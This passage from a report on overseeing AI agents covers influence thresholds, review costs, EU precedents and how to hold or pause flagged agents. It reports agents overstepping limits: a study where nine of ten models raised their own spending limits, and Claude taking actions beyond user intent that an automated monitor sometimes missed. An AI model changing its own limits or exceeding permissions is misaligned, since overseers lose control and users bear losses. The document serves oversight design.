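Other organisations can fill part of this gap. If the agents run on rented hardware, the cloud provider may notice a large deployment and ask the customer to show that it has adopted measures such as identifiers. If they run on the owner's hardware, only the services they interact with can see them. Chan and colleagues suggest that these services could require an identifier. For example, a bank might refuse a privately run agent without one. But the agent may be able to use the bank's website as a person would. Tests to tell people from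 software may not stop it, and identity checks would have to catch false or stolen documents.

Owners who want to comply also need somewhere to get an identifier. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms have no incentive to issue identifiers to agents they don't control. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. No equivalent exists for agents. Even with one, cancelling an identifier would be hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Identifiers that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

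Requiring identifiers before such an issuer exists would push people towards commercial deployers and increase those deployers' power. Chan and colleagues raise a milder option, in which courts would consider compliance when deciding how much an owner must pay for harm an agent caused. This would give careful owners a reason to identify their agents, but would do little to influence someone who expects never to be found.

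Totals by model are least reliable when users run the model privately. A company that runs its own agents can add up their payments, and its banks can help. But if 10,000 people download the same model and run it at home, its developer may not know who they are or what their agents do. A fault in the model could affect all 10,000 users at once, and the first evidence might be separate complaints from each of them to different banks.

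## Setting the threshold: missed cases against false alarms

An overseer who can add up an agent's activity still has to decide how much should trigger a flag. If the threshold is too low, reviewers spend their time on false alarms (flags on agents that turn out to be acting properly), but if it is too high, they miss agents that someone should have stopped.

### What a review costs and what it saves

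A review is worth doing if it saves more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent is failing, L its exposure, s the share of the loss that a review would prevent, and c the cost of the review. Then the overseer should review the agent when

p × s × L > c

This is the expected loss from earlier, reduced to the part that a reviewer can do something about. If the exposure is simply the sum of money under the agent's control, the overseer can solve for the threshold:

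threshold = c / (p × s)

Suppose a review costs $50 and prevents half the loss a failing agent would cause. If one agent in 100,000 is failing, the threshold is 50 / (0.00001 × 0.5), or $10 million. If one in 1,000 is failing, the threshold is $100,000.

A flag can cost more than the reviewer's time. If it also pauses the agent, and the pause delays $5,000 worth of business, the threshold should be about 100 times higher. If the overseer only records the agent's name, the threshold can be much lower. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents, but most of that cost is the same wherever the threshold is set, so it affects the decision whether to monitor at all.

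The share s depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who only confirms that the user approved the activity prevents almost none of the loss from an authorised agent that malfunctions. As s approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, so no agent is large enough to justify such a review.

### Why the answer depends on a poorly known number

Most of the uncertainty is about p. Suppose a deployer reviews 3,000 agents and finds none failing. The true rate could be 1 in a million, but it could also be about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain no failing agents about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the deployer would need to review about 300,000 agents and find none failing, which would cost $15 million.

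There is even less information about the most severe risks. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues compare two kinds of risk from AI models. One is that a very capable model helps someone cause a catastrophe, and they note that experts disagree about how likely or severe this is. The other is that a widely used model spreads its biases to millions of people, which they think is less severe but almost certainly happening already. The formula handles the second kind of risk much better than the first.

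An overseer doesn't need to know p exactly, though. For an agent that controls $1 million, if p is 1 in 1,000, a $50 review saves $500 on average, so skipping it costs the overseer $450. If p is 1 in 100,000, the review saves $5 on average, so doing it wastes $45. Skipping a needed review therefore costs ten times as much as doing a needless one. If these are the only two possibilities, the review is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 1 in 11 chance that p is the higher rate.

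Extreme losses are a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose that most failures cost $10,000, but one in 10,000 costs $1 billion. The average loss is about $110,000. A deployer that had seen 500 failures would probably have seen none of the $1 billion ones, so it would estimate the average at $10,000 and undervalue review by a factor of 11.

Averaging also counts bankruptcy as just another loss, although a company that can absorb many small losses may not survive one large one. A simple remedy is a second rule that requires a review of any agent that could bankrupt the company, however small p seems. The same goes for agents whose failure could kill people, such as one that runs a DNA synthesiser, because nobody can set a sensible dollar threshold for them.

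### The base-rate problem

Failing agents are probably rare, so even a threshold that catches most of them will mostly flag agents that are working properly. Suppose that 100 of a million agents need stopping and that reviewing each flagged agent takes 15 minutes. A low threshold catches 90 of the 100 and also flags 0.5 per cent of the other agents. A high threshold catches 60 and flags 0.05 per cent of the others.

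| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failing agents caught | 90 | 60 |
| Failing agents missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Total flags | about 5,090 | about 560 |
| Precision (share of flags that are warranted) | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Hours of review | about 1,272 | 140 |

The choice of threshold should depend on review costs and prevented losses, not on precision, which favors the high threshold. The low threshold catches 30 more failing agents and produces 4,530 more flags. At $50 a review, that is $7,550 for each additional agent caught. If a review prevents half the loss, the low threshold is worth the extra cost if those 30 agents have an average exposure above about $15,000.

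This assumes that the overseer has enough reviewers. If the flags all arrive in one week, the low threshold requires 32 people working 40 hours each, and the high one requires four. With the low threshold, four reviewers could check 640 of the 5,090 flags. If they took the flags in random order, they would find about 11 failing agents, compared with 60 under the high threshold. If they started with the largest agents, they would find the same 60 and have time for 80 more reviews. Sorting the flags by exposure therefore makes the exact threshold less important.

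The catch rates in the example are generous, because they assume that failing agents tend to be large. If failing agents were no larger than others, the low threshold would flag 0.5 per cent of them too, which is half an agent on average. Precision would then be 0.01 per cent, the same as if the overseer had picked agents at random. The reviews could still be worthwhile if the flagged agents were large enough. About 5,000 reviews would cost $250,000, and they would pay for themselves if the flagged agents had an average exposure above $1 million. (The formula gives the same figure for a p of 1 in 10,000.)

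Low precision in an influence flag does not necessarily mean the threshold is bad. Precision also depends on which flags count as warranted. A reviewer who looked at Knight Capital's order router in July 2012 would have found it working normally, but might have noticed that the firm's position limit could not block orders. Counting this as a false alarm would discard the most useful kind of result. It makes more sense to count a flag as warranted if the review changed something, such as a limit, a permission or a procedure for stopping the agent.

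### Alert yields in banking and computer security

Banks have long experience with flags that are mostly false alarms. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. These banks reviewed about 16 million money-laundering alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of about 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

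Multiplying the two rates suggests that about one alert in 600 interested an investigator. This is a rough estimate, because one report can cover several alerts and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The institute was also arguing for changes to the rules, so it had a reason to publicise low yields. At 15 minutes an alert, reviewing 16 million alerts would take 4 million hours, or the full-time work of about 2,200 people.

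Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed computer security analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms, but attributed most of them to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was looking for but the cause is legitimate activity. Most influence flags will also be benign triggers. Better detection won't reduce their number, because the agent really did what it was flagged for, such as moving money.

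AI developers can use automated review to screen flagged cases before a person sees them. At Anthropic, as described above, roughly 100,000 agent records a week go to further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. At 15 minutes each, one person could review 50 cases in less than two days, while 100,000 would take more than 600 people a full week. Automated review saves time safely only if it rarely discards a case that a person would have acted on. Anthropic's system also looks for suspicious behaviour rather than influence, and no deployer seems to have published the yield of an influence flag.

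### Fixed, relative, growth-based and tiered thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as $10,000 a day, is easy to understand, and a deployer can tell in advance whether an agent will cross it. A relative threshold depends on the other agents. Röttger and colleagues mention two relative thresholds for deciding which companies should report how many people use their AI models. The threshold could move over time to cover either the 100 largest providers or 90 per cent of all users.

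These can differ greatly. Röttger and colleagues expect a few providers to serve most users and many small ones to serve the rest, and agents may well follow the same pattern. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents. The largest moves $1 million a day, the second largest moves half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on.

| Threshold | Agents flagged | Share of all money moved | Agents flagged if every agent triples its volume |
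|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10,000 a day | 100 | 53% | 300 |
| The 100 largest agents | 100 | 53% | 100 |
| The largest agents that together move 90% of the money | about 3,760 | 90% | about 3,760 |

Covering 90 per cent of the money would mean reviewing more than a third of the agents, including some that move less than $300 a day. The top-100 rule makes staffing easy because the workload stays steady. But if every agent triples its volume, the rule misses 200 agents that have just reached a level the overseer used to consider worth reviewing. It would also flag 100 agents even if every agent in the marketplace were trivial. A relative threshold suits an overseer with a limited number of reviewers, but an overseer worried about a particular size of loss is better off with a fixed one.

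A growth-based threshold flags an agent when its indicator rises quickly, for example when it doubles in a week. An agent that moves $10,000 in its first week and doubles that amount every week crosses this threshold at $20,000, six weeks before it crosses a fixed threshold of $1 million. The rule also flags an agent that goes from $1 to $2, which an overseer can prevent by adding a minimum size. It never flags an agent that has always moved $30 million a week, so the overseer needs a fixed threshold as well.

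Growth matters even for a fixed threshold, because an agent can keep growing while it waits for a review. If the overseer doesn't want any agent to exceed some size without a review, the threshold should be

threshold = largest acceptable size / 2^(delay / doubling time)

If an agent doubles in size every week and a review takes two weeks to begin, the threshold should be a quarter of the largest acceptable size.

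Online services have grown fast enough to make this a practical problem. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires services to publish their user numbers every six months. The shopping site Temu launched in the EU in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024, according to the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Shein, a rival, opened its marketplace in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024. Both figures are more than twice the DSA's main threshold. The Commission presents its designation of the two sites as evidence that the process is fast. It is fast for a law, but an AI agent can grow as much within hours.

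A tiered threshold applies more demanding responses to larger agents. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and each tier adds its response to those of the tiers below it.

| Response | Cost | Additional share of loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of permissions and limits | $0.50 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Review by a person | $50 | 45% | about $1.1 million |
| Simulated failure, with staff practising a shutdown | $5,000 | 40% | $125 million |

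Tiers are probably the best choice for most deployers, because with a single threshold they would have to treat an agent with $1.2 million like one with $500 million. Röttger and colleagues also use two levels. A provider with a few thousand users would report how many it has, and a model's reach would count as a possible source of systemic risk (risk to society at large) only when the model had millions of users across all providers.

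Each of these thresholds also needs a rule for when a flag ends. Otherwise, an agent that hovers around $1 million could cross the threshold every few days and trigger a new review each time. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a provider keep reporting until it can show it no longer meets the threshold. The DSA is stricter. The Commission can revoke a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a whole year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

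### Combining the four indicators

Chan and colleagues list transactions, compute, sub-agents and physical systems, but do not explain how to combine them. The natural reading is that crossing any one threshold is enough to flag an agent. An overseer could instead add or multiply the four indicators to get a single score.

To compare these rules, we can divide each indicator by its own threshold, so that 1 means the agent is exactly at the threshold. For example, the overseer might flag a sum above 2 or a product above 0.1.

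| | Payroll agent | Factory agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Compute | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Sub-agents | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Physical systems | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Any one above 1 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Sum | 3: flag | 3.2: flag | 1.5: no flag |
| Product | 0: no flag | 0.41: flag | 0.0012: no flag |

Flagging an agent that crosses any one threshold is the easiest rule to explain, and a low value on one indicator can't offset a high value on another. But the rule misses the factory agent, which is fairly high on every indicator but crosses no threshold. It also produces more false alarms. If each of the four indicators flags a different 0.5 per cent of ordinary agents, together they flag 2 per cent, or about 20,000 in a million. To keep the total at 0.5 per cent, the overseer would have to raise each threshold until it flagged only about 0.125 per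 cent.

Adding the indicators together would flag the factory agent, but someone has to decide how to weight them, for example how many sub-agents are as worrying as a million dollars. Dividing each indicator by its threshold before adding doesn't avoid this decision, because the thresholds then set the weights. The most defensible weights come from estimating how much damage an agent could do through each channel. The score is then an estimate of exposure, which the overseer can use in the formula above.

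Multiplying all four indicators is a bad idea, because a zero on any one makes the product zero. A payroll agent with a zero on any other indicator would never be flagged, however much money it moved. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities whose product is meaningful, such as the number of sub-agents and the amount each may spend, which together give the total they may spend.

EU law takes another approach for AI models, combining a numerical threshold with judgement. A model can count as posing systemic risk because of its training compute, or because the Commission designates it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, designation rests on an overall assessment of criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, but the recital doesn't weight them. An overseer of agents could likewise flag any agent that crosses one threshold,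 and let reviewers add agents like the factory one by judgement. This is flexible, but deployers would find it harder to predict which agents would be flagged.

### Checking a threshold against the evidence

A deployer can test a threshold by replaying past incidents to see whether it would have raised a flag early enough. In the incidents described earlier, a threshold of 50 agents in contact would have flagged the group behind the Hugging Face attack two days before it happened, but a threshold on accelerator-hours would probably have missed ROME's mining. The deployer should also replay ordinary weeks to count the false alarms.

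Catching a few known incidents is weak evidence that a threshold works. If a threshold catches all four incidents it is tested on, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 47 per cent, since a threshold with that rate would catch all four about 5 per cent of the time. People also tend to choose thresholds with the known incidents in mind, and nobody can test a threshold on incidents that went unnoticed.

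Replaying past incidents requires records that some deployers promise not to keep. Chan and colleagues mention that Google's "no-logging" terms for its language models still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. That is long enough to investigate a recent alert, but too short to replay an incident from last year. A deployer with such terms could keep daily totals for each agent without keeping what the agent read or wrote.

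Missed cases are among the agents without a flag, so the deployer has to check those agents too, but a random sample is an inefficient way to do it. In the base-rate example, the high threshold misses 40 failing agents among more than 999,000 without a flag. A random sample of 1,000 would take 250 hours to review and have only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of the 40. Finding none would show only that the failure rate among agents without a flag is probably below 0.3 per cent, which still allows for 3,000 missed agents.

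The deployer does better to sample most heavily just below the threshold, where a missed failure would do the most harm. It can then use those reviews to estimate p for the agents that a lower threshold would add, and decide whether to lower it. The deployer can also look for splitting. If 400 agents move between $95,000 and $100,000 a day and only 50 move between $100,000 and $105,000, some principals are probably staying below a $100,000 threshold on purpose.

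A new threshold has no past results to check. Röttger and colleagues call this the cold start problem and suggest collecting reports for several months before setting any numbers. A deployer could do the same by counting the flags that various thresholds would have produced, without acting on them. But large agents would go without review in the meantime, so a provisional threshold for the very largest is sensible.

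The DSA is one example of scheduled revision. Its main threshold is 45 million monthly users, or 10 per cent of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level. That is about 22 million people, and by late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million. The law also required a review by November 2025 and requires a broader evaluation by November 2027.

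In the first review, the European Commission concluded that the threshold was well calibrated. Its evidence came mostly from the services that had crossed the threshold, which were more numerous and varied than it had expected. This evidence shows that the threshold catches relevant services, but not how many harmful ones it misses. A deployer that looked only at its flagged agents would likewise not know how many harmful agents its threshold had missed.

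### Legal thresholds on reach

European law already sets thresholds based on how many people or businesses use a service or model. These are useful precedents because crossing one leads to scrutiny without any finding of wrongdoing. They differ in how far they let a company argue that it is harmless despite its size.

| Law | Threshold | What follows | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
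| AI Act, capability | 10^25 operations in training | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Argue, when notifying the Commission, that it does not |
| AI Act, reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The law presumes a high impact on the market, one criterion for designation | Ask for reassessment six months after a designation |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Commission designates the service | Challenge the designation in court |
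| Digital Markets Act | Set numbers for size and use | The law presumes that the service is an important gateway between businesses and customers | Argue, when notifying the Commission, that it is not |

The 10,000-user figure comes from Annex XIII of the AI Act, and the presumption it creates settles only one of several criteria that the European Commission considers. *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, gives companies a formal right of rebuttal only under the capability rule. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission and must show that specific characteristics make its model an exception. After a designation, it needs new reasons to have the decision reassessed.

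The DSA relies much more on the number itself. It treats services with more than 45 million users as posing systemic risks, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a Columbia University project. Amazon challenged its store's designation in court, arguing that a marketplace connects buyers with sellers and does not create systemic risks as a social network might, according to Courthouse News. The court rejected the challenge in November 2025.

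Rebuttal sometimes works. In November 2025 Apple notified the European Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the power of large technology companies, and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed ten weeks later (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). It did so because relatively few people in the EU use Apple Maps and the scale of Apple Ads is very limited (The Brussels Times, *Low usage of Apple Ads, Maps spares firm extra EU regulatory scrutiny*, 2026). The Commission will keep monitoring both in case this changes.

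This is a good model for influence flags. The overseer could presume that an agent above the threshold needs a full review, and let the deployer rebut this by showing that the exposure is smaller than the indicator suggests. For example, an agent that moves $5 million a day might do so only between two accounts of the same company. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the deployer, which knows much more about the agent than the overseer does. As with Apple, an exemption should lapse if the facts change.

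Whether a service crosses a legal threshold can also depend on how its users are counted. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but only for ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes that figure as a slice of the total. ChatGPT would have crossed the threshold of 45 million under almost any definition. The gaming platform Roblox, designated the same day, had estimated 46.6 million users, so a definition that excluded 4 per cent of them would have left it below the threshold.

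Röttger and colleagues would count as users only people who send a model more than a minimum number of requests in a month, which excludes one-off visitors. They prefer counting users to counting a provider's staff or revenue, because a small company can serve many people. They also warn that one customer who connects to a model through software may be running a service with thousands of users, so that service's operator should report too.

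Reach is still a poor substitute for the four indicators. A chatbot with 50 million users may only be able to write text, while the ledger agent has one user and access to $50 million. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude models used in critical settings such as infrastructure and finance, where a model could pose a systemic risk even with few users.

### Whether any law sets an influence threshold for agents

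No jurisdiction seems to have set an influence threshold specifically for AI agents. The EU has the most detailed law on AI, but the European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Act does not define "AI agent" or treat agents as a separate category. The Act's rules for AI systems and models also apply to agents, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it. But a designation applies to the model, regardless of what any one agent built on it does. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

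The Commission could act without a new law, at least for models. It can amend the criteria in Annex XIII, and it has said it could add thresholds alongside the one for training compute. A threshold on one agent's payments or machines would probably need a different legal basis, because these rules concern models.

### Large lawful agents and small harmful ones

Size thresholds burden large, lawful users and miss small, harmful agents, and these two problems need different responses.

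In the Amazon case, the EU's General Court accepted that the DSA's obligations can be costly for large platforms and interfere with their freedom to conduct a business, but it found the interference justified. It held that distinguishing platforms by their number of users was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, because a platform with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal content. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025) summarises the judgment. The General Court was deciding whether lawmakers had stayed within their broad discretion, so the ruling doesn't show that 45 million is the best number.

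For agents, the burden can be much lighter. A $50 review is trivial for a company whose agent controls $10 million, if the agent can keep working during the review. The overseer can also avoid repeat reviews that would reveal nothing new. If the overseer flags an agent again only when its exposure doubles, the agent will have six more reviews as its exposure grows from $1 million to $64 million, whereas daily flags could lead to hundreds.

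A size threshold misses small harmful agents, and lowering it enough to catch them would flag nearly every agent. The formula suggests that it is better to use a different p when there is other evidence about an agent. For an ordinary agent with a p of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is $1 million. If the agent has just paid a firm that is not on its approved list, the chance that something is wrong might be 1 in 5, and the threshold falls to $500. The overseer can therefore use anomalies and broken rules to choose which small agents to review, and exposure to help decide which of those to review first.

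This still misses small agents that break no rule and behave normally until they do harm, such as one that helps the wrong person order pathogen samples. For these agents, the closer monitoring in high-risk domains that Chan and colleagues suggest is a better safeguard than any threshold on the four indicators.

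## What to do once an agent is flagged

The pause that Chan and colleagues suggest is only one possible response to a flag. A deployer has other choices, and it can settle most of them before the first flag arrives. A full procedure has six steps:

1. Record what the agent was doing when it crossed the threshold.
2. Hold some or all of its activity, or let it carry on.
3. Ask the user and the deployer's staff about the activity.
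4. Decide whether the exposure is acceptable.
5. Release the agent or restrict it.
6. Report the result to the people it affects.

A hypothetical tour operator reserves hotel rooms using an agent that a software firm deployed. The agent normally spends $200,000 a day, and the firm reviews any agent that passes $1 million. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the agent passes $1 million after paying deposits on 5,000 rooms in a city that will host a festival. It has 40 sub-agents negotiating with hotels. Its next payment is $300,000 for 1,500 more rooms, which a hotel chain will stop holding if the money does not arrive by 6 p.m.

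### What to record and what to hold

The firm should make a record before it places a hold on the agent, because a hold can destroy evidence by shutting down sub-agents or letting requests expire. The record should cover the agent's recent payments, balance, permissions and sub-agents, and the actions it was about to take. The firm should also name a person to receive the flag, which may otherwise go unread like the emails at Knight Capital.

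The firm can then choose how much to hold.

| What the firm holds | What the agent can still do | Cost if the agent is working properly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | None |
| The $300,000 payment | Make other payments | The 1,500 rooms, if the hold lasts past 6 p.m. |
| Growth in influence | Spend up to $1 million in any 24 hours, with its present sub-agents | The 1,500 rooms and any other extra bookings |
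| The agent and its sub-agents | Nothing | All of Friday evening's business |

A hold on growth suits an agent that has grown large slowly. The supplier-paying agent described earlier moved $30 million a week, and that amount grew by 2 per cent a week, so a hold would delay about $600,000 of the next week's payments and let the other $30 million through.

A short calculation shows when stopping the whole agent is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the agent is failing, r the money it would lose per hour, and h the hourly cost of stopping it, the firm should stop it when

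p × r > h

The length of the review doesn't affect the decision, because a longer review raises the expected loss from letting the agent run and the loss from stopping it by the same factor. If the booking agent spends $100,000 an hour and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, letting it run costs $10 an hour on average. Stopping it might cost $2,000 an hour in lost bookings, so the firm should let it run during the review. If the agent has also just paid a hotel that doesn't seem to exist, the chance of failure might be 1 in 5. The expected loss from letting it run is then $20,000 an hour, so the firm should stop it.

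Size alone will therefore seldom justify stopping an agent entirely, unless its failure could bankrupt someone or kill people. Holding a single large payment is easier to justify, because a short delay usually does little harm. At the same odds of 1 in 10,000, holding an irreversible $5 million transfer for an hour saves $500 on average, if the reviewer would recognise a bad transfer.

When the firm stops the whole agent, it also has to find the sub-agents. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one. The firm can partly get around this by suspending the account they all pay from, which stops even unknown sub-agents from spending. But a sub-agent with its own login at a hotel's website could still make reservations.

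### When nobody answers

The tour operator's manager may have gone home by 4 p.m. on a Friday, so the firm has to decide in advance whether no reply counts as approval or refusal.

In two existing products, an agent that has been stopped does not resume without a person's approval. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no way to ask anyone, the software ends the run. Coinbase's auto-stop lasts until the customer turns trading back on.

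Keeping payments on hold until someone answers is the right default, because otherwise an attacker could wait for a weekend, when nobody may be there to object. The firm could ask for several contacts so that the tour operator is less likely to lose its rooms because nobody answered. If each of three people has a 60 per cent chance of answering within half an hour, at least one will answer about 94 per cent of the time, or less often if they tend to be unavailable at the same time.

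Refusal is a bad default where inaction is dangerous. For example, if nobody responds to a flag on an agent that controls a hospital's heating, the heating should revert to ordinary thermostats rather than switch off.

### Stopping without causing damage

Pausing an agent can lose work, but leaving transactions half-finished can be worse. If the firm stops the booking agent after it has paid for a group's flights but before it has paid for their hotel, the travellers may arrive with nowhere to sleep. Database designers avoid this problem by treating linked changes as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that deals with outside companies can't always undo a step, since an airline, for example, may keep the fare. The firm therefore needs to know which steps belong together and to pause the agent only between those groups.

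When an agent that controls a machine is paused for review, the machine should wait somewhere safe. Waymo's cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and some of them blocked traffic. An agent that operates a crane should lower the load before it stops, and one that flies a drone should land it. A drone can hover safely for a minute, but if its battery lasts 20 minutes and the review takes an hour, it will come down before the reviewer decides.

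Attackers can also exploit pauses. A rival could send the booking agent thousands of false customer enquiries until it reserved enough rooms to cross the threshold. If every flag stopped the agent automatically, the rival could halt the tour operator's business. This is another reason to begin with the narrowest hold that limits the loss.

### The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

Very short pauses can work, at least in markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Chan and colleagues mention it as an example of automated programs caught in a destabilising feedback loop.

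The official account of the 2010 flash crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. According to passages quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*, one seller started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on an index of large US companies. The program sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. By 28 seconds past 2.45, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

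The price then fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the gap between the best buying and selling prices briefly widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. This triggered an automatic five-second halt. Drum (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the halt, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The contract went on to gain more than 40 points.

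The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate. If it helped, it did so by giving other traders time to act. CME Group (2010) says they could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange didn't have to identify the seller or stop its program, which kept selling until 2.51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one afternoon, and nobody knows how the price would have moved without the halt. CME Group also has an interest in praising its own safeguard. A second crisis, in individual shares, began at around 2.45 p.m., so the halt in futures did not protect the whole market. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

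A deployer could copy this design where many agents trade with one another and a sudden price change suggests they are reacting to each other. A five-second hold would achieve nothing for the booking agent, because no reviewer or hotel could do anything useful in that time.

### What the user's approval shows

Chan and colleagues propose checking for the user's explicit approval, which shows that the activity is authorised. What else it shows depends on what the user is asked. If the firm asks the tour operator's manager whether the agent may book rooms for the festival, she will say yes. If it asks whether she wants 6,500 rooms, she may reply that the company has sold 650 places and the agent has added a zero.

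Automated checks can mistake a user's words for consent to a dangerous action. Anthropic tested the automated check in auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A request for approval should therefore state the amount, the recipients and whether the action is reversible.

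The firm must also trace the approval to a person. In a sub-agent's own records, every task looks like a user request because the instructions come from another agent. Anthropic's system checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see whether the user requested it.

Even a well-informed user usually can't judge whether the agent is safe. The manager knows how many customers she has, but not whether the agent would pay a hotel twice if a confirmation went missing. The firm's engineers can answer that question.

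She also cannot consent on behalf of other people. If the company really did want 6,500 rooms to resell at three times the price, she would approve the payment at once, and the visitors who had to pay the higher prices would have no say. An approval check is weakest in cases like this, because the user gains from the activity that harms others.

### How carefully people review requests

The check also depends on users thinking before they approve. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands one by one. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), or 93 per cent according to the company's earlier account of auto mode. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

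A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and once in each session the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

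Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline over a session still fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Influence flags should cause less fatigue because they are rare. But rarity alone may not be enough, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A more hopeful figure in the same article is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch danger. It does suggest that people think harder about a proposal than about one more command in a long series. An influence flag can resemble a plan if it describes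 the agent's whole activity and looks different from everyday requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that developers leave most oversight work to users without giving them the means to do it. They recommend deliberate friction at important moments, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers. They also describe anchoring bias, in which people who see an AI system's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A reviewer of the booking agent could avoid this by estimating how many rooms the festival needs before reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic takes a stricter approach with auto mode and hides the agent's explanations from the check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

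Automating routine decisions, as Anthropic does, leaves people with fewer requests to handle, but it could make them worse at handling the rest. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators have when they need to step in. A reviewer who sees one serious flag a month needs drills to stay in practice. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

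### Limits the agent cannot change

Limits and approvals work only if the agent can't change the limits or give the approvals itself. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending limit at least once. Limits should therefore be kept on a server where the agent can't change them, as Coinbase's are, and the user should approve changes through a device or account that the agent can't use.

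The agent can't be relied on to watch its own spending. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports that models good enough to write code were poor judges of when their work justified spending more, and advises keeping the control in a separate system. Ramp has a commercial reason to say this, because its customers are businesses that want to control their spending, but the advice is still sound.

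The limits also need protection from unauthorized changes by people. According to ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, a developer at the computer security firm OX Security found that he could raise the company's spending limit on the coding tool Cursor to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator was not notified.

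### Who should decide

A second reviewer is worthwhile when someone wants to raise a limit or approve a large, irreversible action. The second reviewer should not report to the first or gain from the approval. A second inattentive reviewer helps little. If each reviewer had a 17 per cent chance of catching a dangerous request, two working independently would have about a 31 per cent chance, and a lower one if each relied on the other to check.

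The deployer should decide whether to release a flagged agent when the question is technical, when the user can't be reached, or when someone may have stolen the user's login. It can also see whether other customers' agents have the same fault. But a software firm that deploys a booking agent, for example, earns money when the agent runs, so the firm has a reason to release it quickly.

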